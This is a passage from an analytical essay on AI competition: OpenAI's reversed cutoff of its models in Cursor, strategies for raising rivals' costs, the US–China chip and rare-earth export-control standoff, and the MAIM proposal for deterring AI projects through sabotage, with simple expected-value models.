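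OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal strengthened it. IDC described access to models as having become "a competitive instrument".

The cutoff did little to weaken Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. Users could also still use the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk said he "couldn't care less". OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, which helped customers but also gave SpaceX time to prepare.

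Anthropic did the opposite, promising more computing power to run its models in Cursor. Those models already handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, so Anthropic may have had more to lose by leaving. OpenAI's departure would also have given it a chance to win more users.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and never carried out the cutoff. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement to keep OpenAI's models, including Astra, in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

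So the threat may have worked better as a bargaining tool than it would have as an attack. OpenAI had said it was worried about misuse, and it obtained more protection against it. But it also kept a customer and a route to many programmers, and the companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Without those terms, it is hard to say which side gave up more.

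Musk had also sued OpenAI, seeking $150 billion for what he said was its abandonment of its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the case because he had sued too late. Lawsuits between rivals can be expensive even when they fail, but this one didn't stop the companies from making a deal later that year.

### Who controls the computing power?

Cutting off a rival's access to a model does less damage than cutting off its access to compute, the processing power it needs to train and run its own models. IDC (2026) called the supply of advanced chips the main factor limiting the development of leading models. A company without enough of these chips may know how to build a better model but be unable to train it.

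Long contracts for compute ordinarily serve to guarantee the AI company enough chips and the supplier enough income to pay for the data centre it is building. But if chips are scarce, whatever one company reserves is unavailable to the others, at least until manufacturers make more. Whether a contract is also meant to weaken rivals depends largely on whether the buyer uses what it reserves.

Customers may sign a contract that excludes a supplier's competitors even if they understand its effect. Ellison gives an example, restated here in dollars, based on the work of Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton. It costs a supplier $50 to provide something that a customer values at $100. A newcomer may be able to provide it too, at a cost equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100.

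Without a contract, the newcomer enters if its cost is below $50, and competition brings the price down to $50. Otherwise the customer pays the first supplier $100. On average, the customer therefore gains $25 and the first supplier earns $25.

Now suppose the customer agrees to buy from the first supplier for $75 or pay a penalty of $50. To win the customer, the newcomer can charge at most $25, so it enters only if its cost is below that. The customer now gains $25 for certain, so it has no reason to refuse the contract. The first supplier earns $31.25 on average. The newcomer bears the whole cost, because it stays out even if it could do the job for $30.

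A cloud company could use such a contract to keep an AI developer from moving to another cloud, and the developer could do the same with its business customers. But long partnerships don't always exclude others. Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners in February 2026, the two companies said the terms of their relationship had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI could therefore add partners without ending its partnership with Microsoft. This is only slight evidence about such contracts in general, since their terms may differ.

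SpaceX uses its computing power and also sells it. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Colossus at more than 700,000 chips and notes that SpaceX's deals to provide computing power can be terminated. Sacra researches private companies for investors, so its interest is in whether the income will last. A customer that competes with SpaceX in AI could also worry that, if SpaceX can end a deal at short notice, it could cut off computing power when the customer needs it most. Selling computing power to a rival brings in income and may also give SpaceX leverage over that rival.

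### What limits these moves?

Competition law is one obstacle. Salop and Scheffman suggested asking whether a measure profits the dominant company, injures its competitors and harms consumers. American law forbids unreasonable conduct by a company that intends to monopolise a market and has a dangerous probability of succeeding. In 1983, for example, AT&T lost a case over raising costs for companies that wanted to enter the long-distance telephone business.

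It is hard to tell whether AI companies acted to weaken their rivals, because most of their moves had a plausible commercial reason. Alcoa's alleged contracts would have been hard to explain as anything but an attack on its competitors, whereas SpaceX bought a popular product and OpenAI had already had trouble with Musk's companies. Checking whether a company sells below cost wouldn't help either, because a company that raises its rivals' costs can charge more than before. The strategy also doesn't require a monopoly in the usual sense, so a regulator that looks only for very large market shares could miss it.

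A company has to persuade or pay its suppliers not to sell to a rival, while a government can order them not to, as the United States does with export controls on chips.

Weakening one rival is less attractive when a company has several. Suppose three equal companies compete for the prize of 100. Each spends 22.2 and nets 11.1. If the leader halves the effectiveness of one rival, that rival does best to drop out, and the leader and the remaining rival each net 25. Both gain 13.9, although only the leader invested in weakening the third company. If the leader instead doubles its own effectiveness, it nets 36 and each of the others nets 4. The leader gained equally from strengthening itself and weakening its rival when there were two companies, but with three, strengthening itself is much better unless it can weaken both rivals at once.

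Something similar could have happened at Cursor, because a company that hurts one competitor may mainly help another. If OpenAI had left, it would have lost sales, and Anthropic would have picked up some of the users.

Shared suppliers offer some protection too. Microsoft and Amazon could sell Cursor's users access to OpenAI's models even while OpenAI was planning to stop supplying Cursor directly. A cloud company that serves several AI developers earns money from all of them, so it has a reason to keep them all in business. The protection is weaker if the supplier develops its own models or one of its customers buys it.

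A company that has downloaded a model with published weights can keep running it whatever the developer decides later, although it will still need chips and may not get the next version. Such a model also gives customers an alternative when prices rise. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, raising a rival's costs is less profitable when customers are more sensitive to price.

A company can also retaliate by publishing its model's weights, which a competitor can't easily prevent. Once it has trained a good model, it can give the model away even if it has lost most of its customers and couldn't afford a price war. A successful company has a strong reason not to do this, because it would be giving away what it sells. A failing company has less to lose, so it may be more willing to publish, just as a company that is falling behind may take more risks. A leader that takes a rival's customers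 could therefore make this form of retaliation more likely.

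## Do chip and mineral controls leave the other state able to retaliate?

Governments can cut off a rival's supplies on a far larger scale than Alcoa allegedly did. The United States can forbid Nvidia, an American designer of AI chips, to sell them to China. China can stop its refineries from selling rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85% and China's share of rare-earth refining at roughly 90%. Each state can therefore retaliate by withholding something the other can't easily replace, and each is trying to escape this threat.

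Businesses created most of this dependence while looking for efficient suppliers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments can use it against other states. Networks of trade, finance and information tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other nodes. A state can monitor what its rivals send through a hub (the "panopticon" effect) or cut them off from it (the "chokepoint" effect) if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the orders. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international payments. On the internet, the United States could monitor other states but not cut them off, because it had no institutions that could demand their disconnection.

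Fishman adds that a dominant market share gives a country little leverage if buyers can soon find a substitute, or if cutting them off hurts the seller just as much. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shops ran out when China curbed exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace, and China gives up little by withholding them, since it earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium, a rare earth, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

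### From chips to minerals and back

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022, under President Joe Biden. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". After Biden expanded the restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. These minerals go into semiconductors and weapons, and observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

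In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford had temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it uses in Tomahawk missiles. The Trump administration agreed to lower its tariffs in return for better supplies. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the administration also allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits, three months after stopping them in April.

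The same thing happened in the autumn. On 29 September the United States announced a rule to extend its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 9 October China announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on selling China critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States cut tariffs by ten percentage points and postponed the subsidiaries rule, according to Antena 3's *China ridică temporar restricțiile*.

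In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security judges each application separately, and China can receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers do. The bureau still refuses licences for more powerful chips by default.

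The truce came to depend on an unwritten bargain that Washington would add no new technology restrictions as long as China kept supplying minerals (NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*). The United States tested that bargain in mid-November 2026, days before another meeting between Trump and Xi, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

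A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to countries from which chips might reach China, including Singapore and Malaysia.

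This is where the main controls stood in early December 2026:

| Control | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on the most advanced AI chips | From 2022 | In force |
| US limits on H200-class chips | From 2022 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| US limits on remote access to chips | November 2026 | In force since 19 November |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
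| Chinese licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Chinese licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

### What the chip controls left alone

In the strike inequality, G is here the benefit of a new American chip restriction, L is the damage from China's retaliation, and q is the chance that China can retaliate effectively. Chip controls may slow China's AI companies, but China can still withhold the rare earths it refines. The controls therefore do not reduce q or L, and in 2025 China retaliated so effectively that Washington gave way twice.

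If L is $600 billion, even a 10% chance of retaliation costs $60 billion on average, which is a lot to risk for a single export rule. But L is probably smaller, because neodymium isn't one of the seven metals on China's April list, although many neodymium magnets also contain one that is. And in 2025 the two governments reached a deal before a shortage could cause damage on that scale.

Spending on other sources of minerals reduces L. As with the investments in the worked example, it makes a new chip rule worthwhile only if it brings L below a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington values the rule at $100 billion and sees an even chance that China will retaliate. The rule is then worth the risk only if L is below $200 billion. New mines that reduce L from $600 billion to $400 billion would make a crisis less painful but wouldn't make the rule worthwhile.

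Fishman thinks the threshold is within reach because the United States only needs enough production outside China to break the monopoly, with the ability to expand it quickly in an emergency. China has done something similar with payments. After the United States cut Russian companies off from parts of its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. The system could keep some of China's trade going if the United States cut China off too, though it can't replace the dollar.

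### How soon could the United States manage without Chinese minerals?

American officials have been optimistic about how soon the United States could break China's hold on rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it could do so in two years, and in November 2026 Trump said the country would have everything it needs in ten months. A typical rare-earth mine, however, takes nine years to start producing.

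Opening mines solves only part of the problem. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths but refined 91% of them, and it made an even larger share of the magnets, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). An American mine that sends its ore to China for refining leaves the United States as exposed to Chinese export curbs as before.

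The Pentagon bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials in 2025, and the Trump administration has proposed a trade zone in which allies would finance mines and refineries together, buy from one another and guarantee minimum prices. The price guarantee may be the most important part, because without it China could respond to a new refinery by cutting prices until the refinery went bankrupt, and investors who expect this won't build one.

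The American armed forces have a firmer deadline. From 1 January 2027, US defence companies may no longer buy magnets containing material that China mined, refined or processed, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), a German market report. The companies will have to find other suppliers, but the rule doesn't create new ones. China still prohibits exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American military users, so the truce does little for weapons makers.

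Chinese exports of magnets and rare earths to the United States are low, probably more because China is reluctant to sell than because American buyers can do without them. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, reports that China's rare earth exports to the United States in the first half of the year were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average. American officials were still complaining in November that magnets were arriving too slowly, and they would have had less reason to complain if buyers had found other suppliers. These figures also do not count Chinese magnets that reach the United States inside products from other countries.

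China may also be making it harder for companies to leave. The US government warned that new Chinese regulations create risks for companies that look for other suppliers or investigate their supply chains, and could let China seize the assets of companies that comply with American export controls (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)). China replied that the regulations target no particular country and that Washington has restricted trade for years. If China uses the regulations this way, it will be protecting its ability to retaliate.

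### Do chip controls preserve a lead?

China is trying to reduce the damage that an American cutoff could do, mainly by making its own chips, but it is still far from making enough. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026) puts 900,000 H200-class chips at twice what China could produce in 2026, which implies a capacity of about 450,000. Introl works in the data-centre business, and its figure is rough. Saif Khan, a former White House official under Biden, estimated in January that a typical leading American AI company owned computing power equal to two million such chips. If both estimates are right, China would need more than four years at its 2026 capacity to produce as much computing power as one of these companies already owned.

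Chinese companies have made up some of the difference abroad. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The rule could therefore greatly reduce China's computing power if the United States enforces it strictly. But it still lets Chinese companies rent computing power for recommending products or videos, and use data centres in the United States. The second exception may suit the American government, which can monitor and shut down a data centre at home more easily than one in Malaysia.

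Supporters see these shortages as proof that the controls work. Khan warned that allowing H200 sales would substantially improve China's AI. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The orders were worth over $50 billion, so the companies presumably couldn't buy comparable chips as easily at home.

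The opposing view is that controls push China to do without American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that selling good chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia. When the United States announced the November rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for its products. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said Beijing wants to wean the country off the United States within two to three years, and that this timetable has sped up.

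Exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China should have tested Sacks's argument, but a US official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Part of the reluctance came from China, where officials had reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*).

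This counts against Sacks's argument, because it suggests that China will support its own chipmakers even when it can buy American chips. But it doesn't prove that the controls were harmless. Beijing may have decided to do without Nvidia because it had learned that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and resuming sales wouldn't change that.

The evidence that controls have deprived China of computing power is stronger than the evidence that they have made it self-sufficient sooner. The latter so far consists mostly of intentions and share prices. But a shortage begins as soon as the chips stop coming, while a chip industry takes years to build. If the United States gains most of what it wants from its lead in the next two or three years, it can accept a more independent China afterwards. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States may have given up long-term influence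 for a short lead.

The controls also reduce America's own ability to retaliate. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to roughly zero in a few years, according to Tom's Hardware, and Washington can't threaten to cut off chips that China isn't buying. Fishman describes a similar choice in planning for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States could try to deter an invasion by making China more dependent on American technology and threatening to withdraw it, or it could withhold the technology now to weaken China's forces beforehand. Within the Trump administration, Secretary of State Marco Rubio has favoured tighter restrictions, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China to become "addicted" to American chips.

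### Use the leverage now or save it?

China can stop rare-earth exports within days, but the United States needs years to replace them. That delay can tempt a rival to strike early. Chinese leaders who believed Bessent's forecast would expect a rare-earth ban to do serious harm for only about two more years. America's chip leverage over China may not last much longer if China keeps to the timetable Wong describes.

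Yet in November 2026 China did not use an easy chance to retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures as soon as the United States announced the remote-access rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The suspension of China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, and letting it lapse would have restored the ban. Instead, China extended the suspension by two months.

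A mineral ban is less tempting to use early than a missile. A government can lift the ban in return for a concession and threaten it again the following year, but if it keeps the ban in place, buyers invest in alternatives. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* points out that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and argues that the weapon will get weaker the more China uses it. In the preventive-war game, a declining player could win everything with a single fight, whereas a state that uses its economic leverage early mainly makes that leverage decline faster. Short bans followed by bargaining make more sense, and China did roughly that in 2025.

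China also had something to lose by retaliating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Beijing should hold off on rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. She thought its best hope of avoiding more chip restrictions was its relationship with Trump (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). That reason to wait may not last. Trump has two years left in office, and his party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, which leaves him less room to keep his promises, according to an analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If Beijing expects the next president to be less willing to bargain, it has a reason to use its leverage while Trump is still in office.

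Short extensions of the truce let China keep threatening to restrict mineral exports without doing so. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told Voice of America that China had suspended the restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its export control system. American companies planning supplies beyond January can't rely on Chinese minerals, which gives them another reason to pay for alternatives.

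The economist Adam Posen concluded that China could win any economic escalation, and that the United States should seek calmer relations until it is less dependent on China. Fishman thinks this underestimates the United States. He argues that the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are harder to replace than refined rare earths, and that in 2018 American export controls nearly destroyed the Chinese telecoms company ZTE within weeks. He blames the retreats of 2025 on Washington's low tolerance for economic pain. If he is right, the United States could also strengthen its position by persuading voters to put up with a shortage, which might take less time than opening a mine. But it would be hard to convince China in advance that voters would put up with one, especially since Washington has just backed down twice.

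China could still retaliate even if the United States had a secure supply of rare earths. Fishman lists batteries and pharmaceuticals among China's other chokepoints. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. On 30 November 2026 China announced that exporters of certain walking and wheel-legged robots will need licences from 29 December, with restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products expected to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Each new control gives the United States another industry to worry about before it has finished replacing Chinese rare earths.

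## Would states attack each other's AI projects?

Chip controls can slow a rival's AI project, but a sufficiently frightened state might try to wreck it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading AI powers can already deter each other by threatening such sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

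### What MAIM threatens

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the proposal's forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence, and so will use force to stop it. Artificial superintelligence here means a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the leading state might use its AI to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself.

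The threatened attacks range, in increasing severity, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to rush, so if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres far from cities and let others see more of what they are doing.

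An attack of this kind would be preventive, because the attacker fears what its rival will be able to do later. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because successful sabotage removes the danger that prompted it, while firing back doesn't save cities that missiles have already destroyed. But this also gives a state a reason to sabotage a rival without warning, which could lead to constant attacks instead of restraint.

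The strike inequality can be adapted to show when an attack would pay. Let E be what a state expects to lose if it leaves the rival's project alone, s the share of that loss an attack would prevent, r the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, and L the damage from retaliation. An attack pays if

sE > rL

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss E is 200. Covert sabotage would prevent 30% of it, with a 20% chance of retaliation that does 200 worth of damage, so it is worth 60 − 40 = 20. Bombing would prevent 70%, but with a 90% chance of a war that does 1,000 worth of damage, so it is worth 140 − 900 = −760. A moderately worried state would try covert sabotage long before it considered bombing.

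According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is partly sympathetic to MAIM, the proposal assumes that sabotage is much cheaper and less likely to fail than other ways of protecting a state's survival, such as investing massively in the race. This must also be true for all the relevant states, and they must all realise it. If only one state can sabotage its rival, the result is closer to an ordinary first-mover advantage than to a stalemate.

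### Could a rival tell when to act?

An AI project becomes more dangerous gradually and mostly out of sight, unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect. A rival can photograph a large data centre from space and estimate its electricity use, but the images won't show whether the project has found a better way to train a model.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes four phases the contest might go through: both states are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. AGI here means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he now works, warns that the phases could blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a clear moment or if outsiders can't observe it.

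This makes it hard to time an attack, and states face the same trade-off as Schelling's radar crews. A state that acts on early signs will sometimes attack a project that would have failed anyway, but one that waits for proof may find that the leader's AI can already protect the leader's networks.

An attacker would also have to judge how much AGI matters. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first. Participants wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. Those who believed it did gave more serious thought to responses that might help American AI but make a crisis less stable. The exercise doesn't show what real leaders would do, but it suggests that two governments with the same intelligence about a rival's project could reach opposite decisions.

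### Would sabotage delay a project for long enough?

Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what the researchers know, and a developer can keep copies of its model's weights elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a project than to end it.

If the leader is six months ahead and a rival's sabotage delays it by four months, it is still two months ahead. A second four-month delay would put the saboteur in front, but the victim will probably have learned from the first attack. If each attack causes half the delay of the one before, the delays are four months, two months, one month and so on. Even an endless series of attacks would then delay the leader by only eight months in total.

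Eight months is enough to overtake this leader, but not to prevent superintelligence. So sabotage might satisfy a state that fears only that its rival will build superintelligence alone, but it would do little for a state that fears any such system because its developers might lose control of it. If the leader sees the saboteur continuing its own project, it will suspect that the saboteur wants to win, whatever the saboteur says about safety, and will have a reason to sabotage that project in return.

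If both states can keep sabotaging each other's projects, neither finishes, which is the stalemate MAIM relies on. But the threat will make the leader slow down voluntarily only if the leader also believes that the attacks will then stop. The saboteur may be unable to promise this credibly, for the same reason that a rising state can't credibly promise to be generous later.

Spreading a project across several sites makes it harder to stop only if it can continue with few enough of them. Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80% chance of disabling it, regardless of what happens at the others. An attack on a single-site project would then stop it 80% of the time. If the project is divided equally among ten sites and needs at least six to continue, an attack on all ten would stop it about 99% of the time. If it needs only two, the attack would stop it about 38% of the time.

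Dispersing its compute protects a project that can make progress with a small part of it. If the project needs most of its compute, dispersal mainly helps by forcing the attacker to mount a much larger operation, which is harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

### Are protected data centres less likely to be attacked?

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND argue that an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they propose to deter conflict over AI by making the systems behind AI more resilient. Wohlstetter made a similar case for protecting bombers, since an enemy gains less by attacking something that will survive.

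Under MAIM, by contrast, a state can deter its rival only while it can still damage the rival's project. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

Either argument can be right, depending on how much the rival expects to lose. The table continues the earlier example and adds a rival that expects to lose 1,800 instead of 200. Protection reduces the share of the loss prevented by covert sabotage from 30% to 5%, but does not make bombing less effective. A rival that does nothing gets zero.

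| | Moderate fear (E = 200) | Extreme fear (E = 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of an unprotected project | 20 | 500 |
| Covert sabotage of a protected project | −30 | 50 |
| Bombing | −760 | 360 |

A moderately frightened rival sabotages an unprotected project and leaves a protected one alone. An extremely frightened rival also prefers to sabotage an unprotected project, but prefers to bomb a protected one. Protection that could withstand bombs would avoid this, but it would take a long time to build, and the rival could see that it would soon be unable to stop the project.

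Schelling welcomed measures that helped nuclear missiles survive an attack because a missile kept for retaliation threatens only those who attack. An AI project protected in a bunker, however, keeps getting more capable. Protecting it is therefore a form of pre-emptive investment, even if the owner only wants to keep out thieves, because it limits how a rival could respond to a bid for dominance.

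This makes the start of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy difficult. It would help most if states first became less afraid of coming second, for instance by making their own economies and armed forces resilient to a rival's AI. It would be riskier to protect the leading project while rivals still believed that coming second meant defeat.

### Where is an AI project vulnerable?

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), by Clancy and Naugle of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, maps the targets for attacks on a state's AI projects. In its model, two states each try to build national power through AI and hold back the other. The model represents a state's AI power mainly by its total computing power, which depends on chips, electricity and cooling water. Training new models also requires data and skilled workers.

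When a state is short of any input, it invests in more, but new capacity arrives after a delay that differs from one input to another. A state with plenty of chips may therefore still have to stop growing because it can't power or cool them. It can get round some limits by using foreign data centres, models or workers, but this makes it depend on other countries.

The most damaging target is whatever a state is shortest of and slowest to replace. Suppose it has enough chips for 100 units of computing power but only enough electricity for 60. Losing 30 units' worth of chips makes no difference, because it can still run 60 units on the remaining chips. Losing 30 units' worth of electricity cuts its usable computing power in half. Export controls on chips may therefore accomplish little against such a state, even if an attack on its power supply may do serious damage.

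When one state feels threatened, it invests more in AI, which gives the other a stronger reason to interfere. Clancy and Naugle have published diagrams of these relationships and sketches of how growth might level off, but haven't yet turned them into a simulation. We can use their model to list what each state might build or attack, but not to predict how often they would attack or whether fear of retaliation would stop them.

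Iran has already shown that data centres can be military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates cloud region went offline.

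The attack disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Some services were still not working normally on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cheap drones can therefore disrupt expensive data centers for more than a week, even when the cloud company has several sites in the region.

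But Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attacks that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports. It was not trying to stop an AI race. It also fired drones and missiles at many other targets in the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military.

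The American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* nevertheless states that the strikes knocked American military systems offline. There is much better public evidence that they disrupted banks and delivery companies.

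In terms of the strike inequality, the data centres added to Iran's retaliatory capacity. Iran could reach valuable American property across the Gulf more easily than data centres in Virginia. A month later it named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies as possible targets, and threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, as Clancy and Naugle recount. It didn't carry out these threats. A country that builds its AI infrastructure near an enemy may gain cheap energy and new customers, but it also gives the enemy targets for retaliation.

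### What the CNAS paper recommended

Six months after the Gulf strikes, several news outlets reported that Stokes, a former American official, wanted to bomb China's data centres. Stokes's paper came out on 27 August 2026. TechRadar put the claim most bluntly, while Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, stayed closer to the paper, writing that the United States should "consider" strikes.

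In the passages that both outlets quote, Stokes says a "laggard state" could infiltrate the leader's facilities or launch cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option he lists is to use missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous, with the greatest risk of escalation. According to Wilkins, Stokes wrote that the laggard "could" try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar quotes the same words but puts "should" in front of them, which presents the option as advice.

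CNAS makes nine recommendations, none of which is bombing. The closest is to run an exercise exploring when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wants Washington to set up diplomatic channels with China about AI and find better ways to track progress towards AGI.

The headlines still had some basis. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, and the options under study included military strikes. A rival cannot reliably tell this preparation for a possible attack from planning an actual one.

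Stokes declines to judge whether or when AGI will arrive, although Wilkins and TechRadar also report that the paper treats it as inevitable. He simply supposes that it is imminent or already exists. He argues that the first state to build it would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. If he is right, E is smaller than MAIM assumes and bombing is even harder to justify. He also doubts that AGI matters as much to Chinese developers as to Silicon Valley, at least for now.

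In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, presented the paper as a sign of how far American thinking had shifted and noted that CNAS has close ties to the US government. It compared attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and said the American effort to contain China's technology had moved from arguments about rules to "fantasies of force". An exercise meant to help officials think clearly about a crisis may therefore make the other side more afraid before one begins. For supporters of MAIM, this is partly desirable because a threat can deter a state only if that state knows about it.

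### When the victim can't be sure who attacked

A state hit by missiles usually knows where they came from, but cyberattacks are harder to trace. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American government networks in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that rogue Chinese civilians, or another country that had planted false clues, could also have been responsible.

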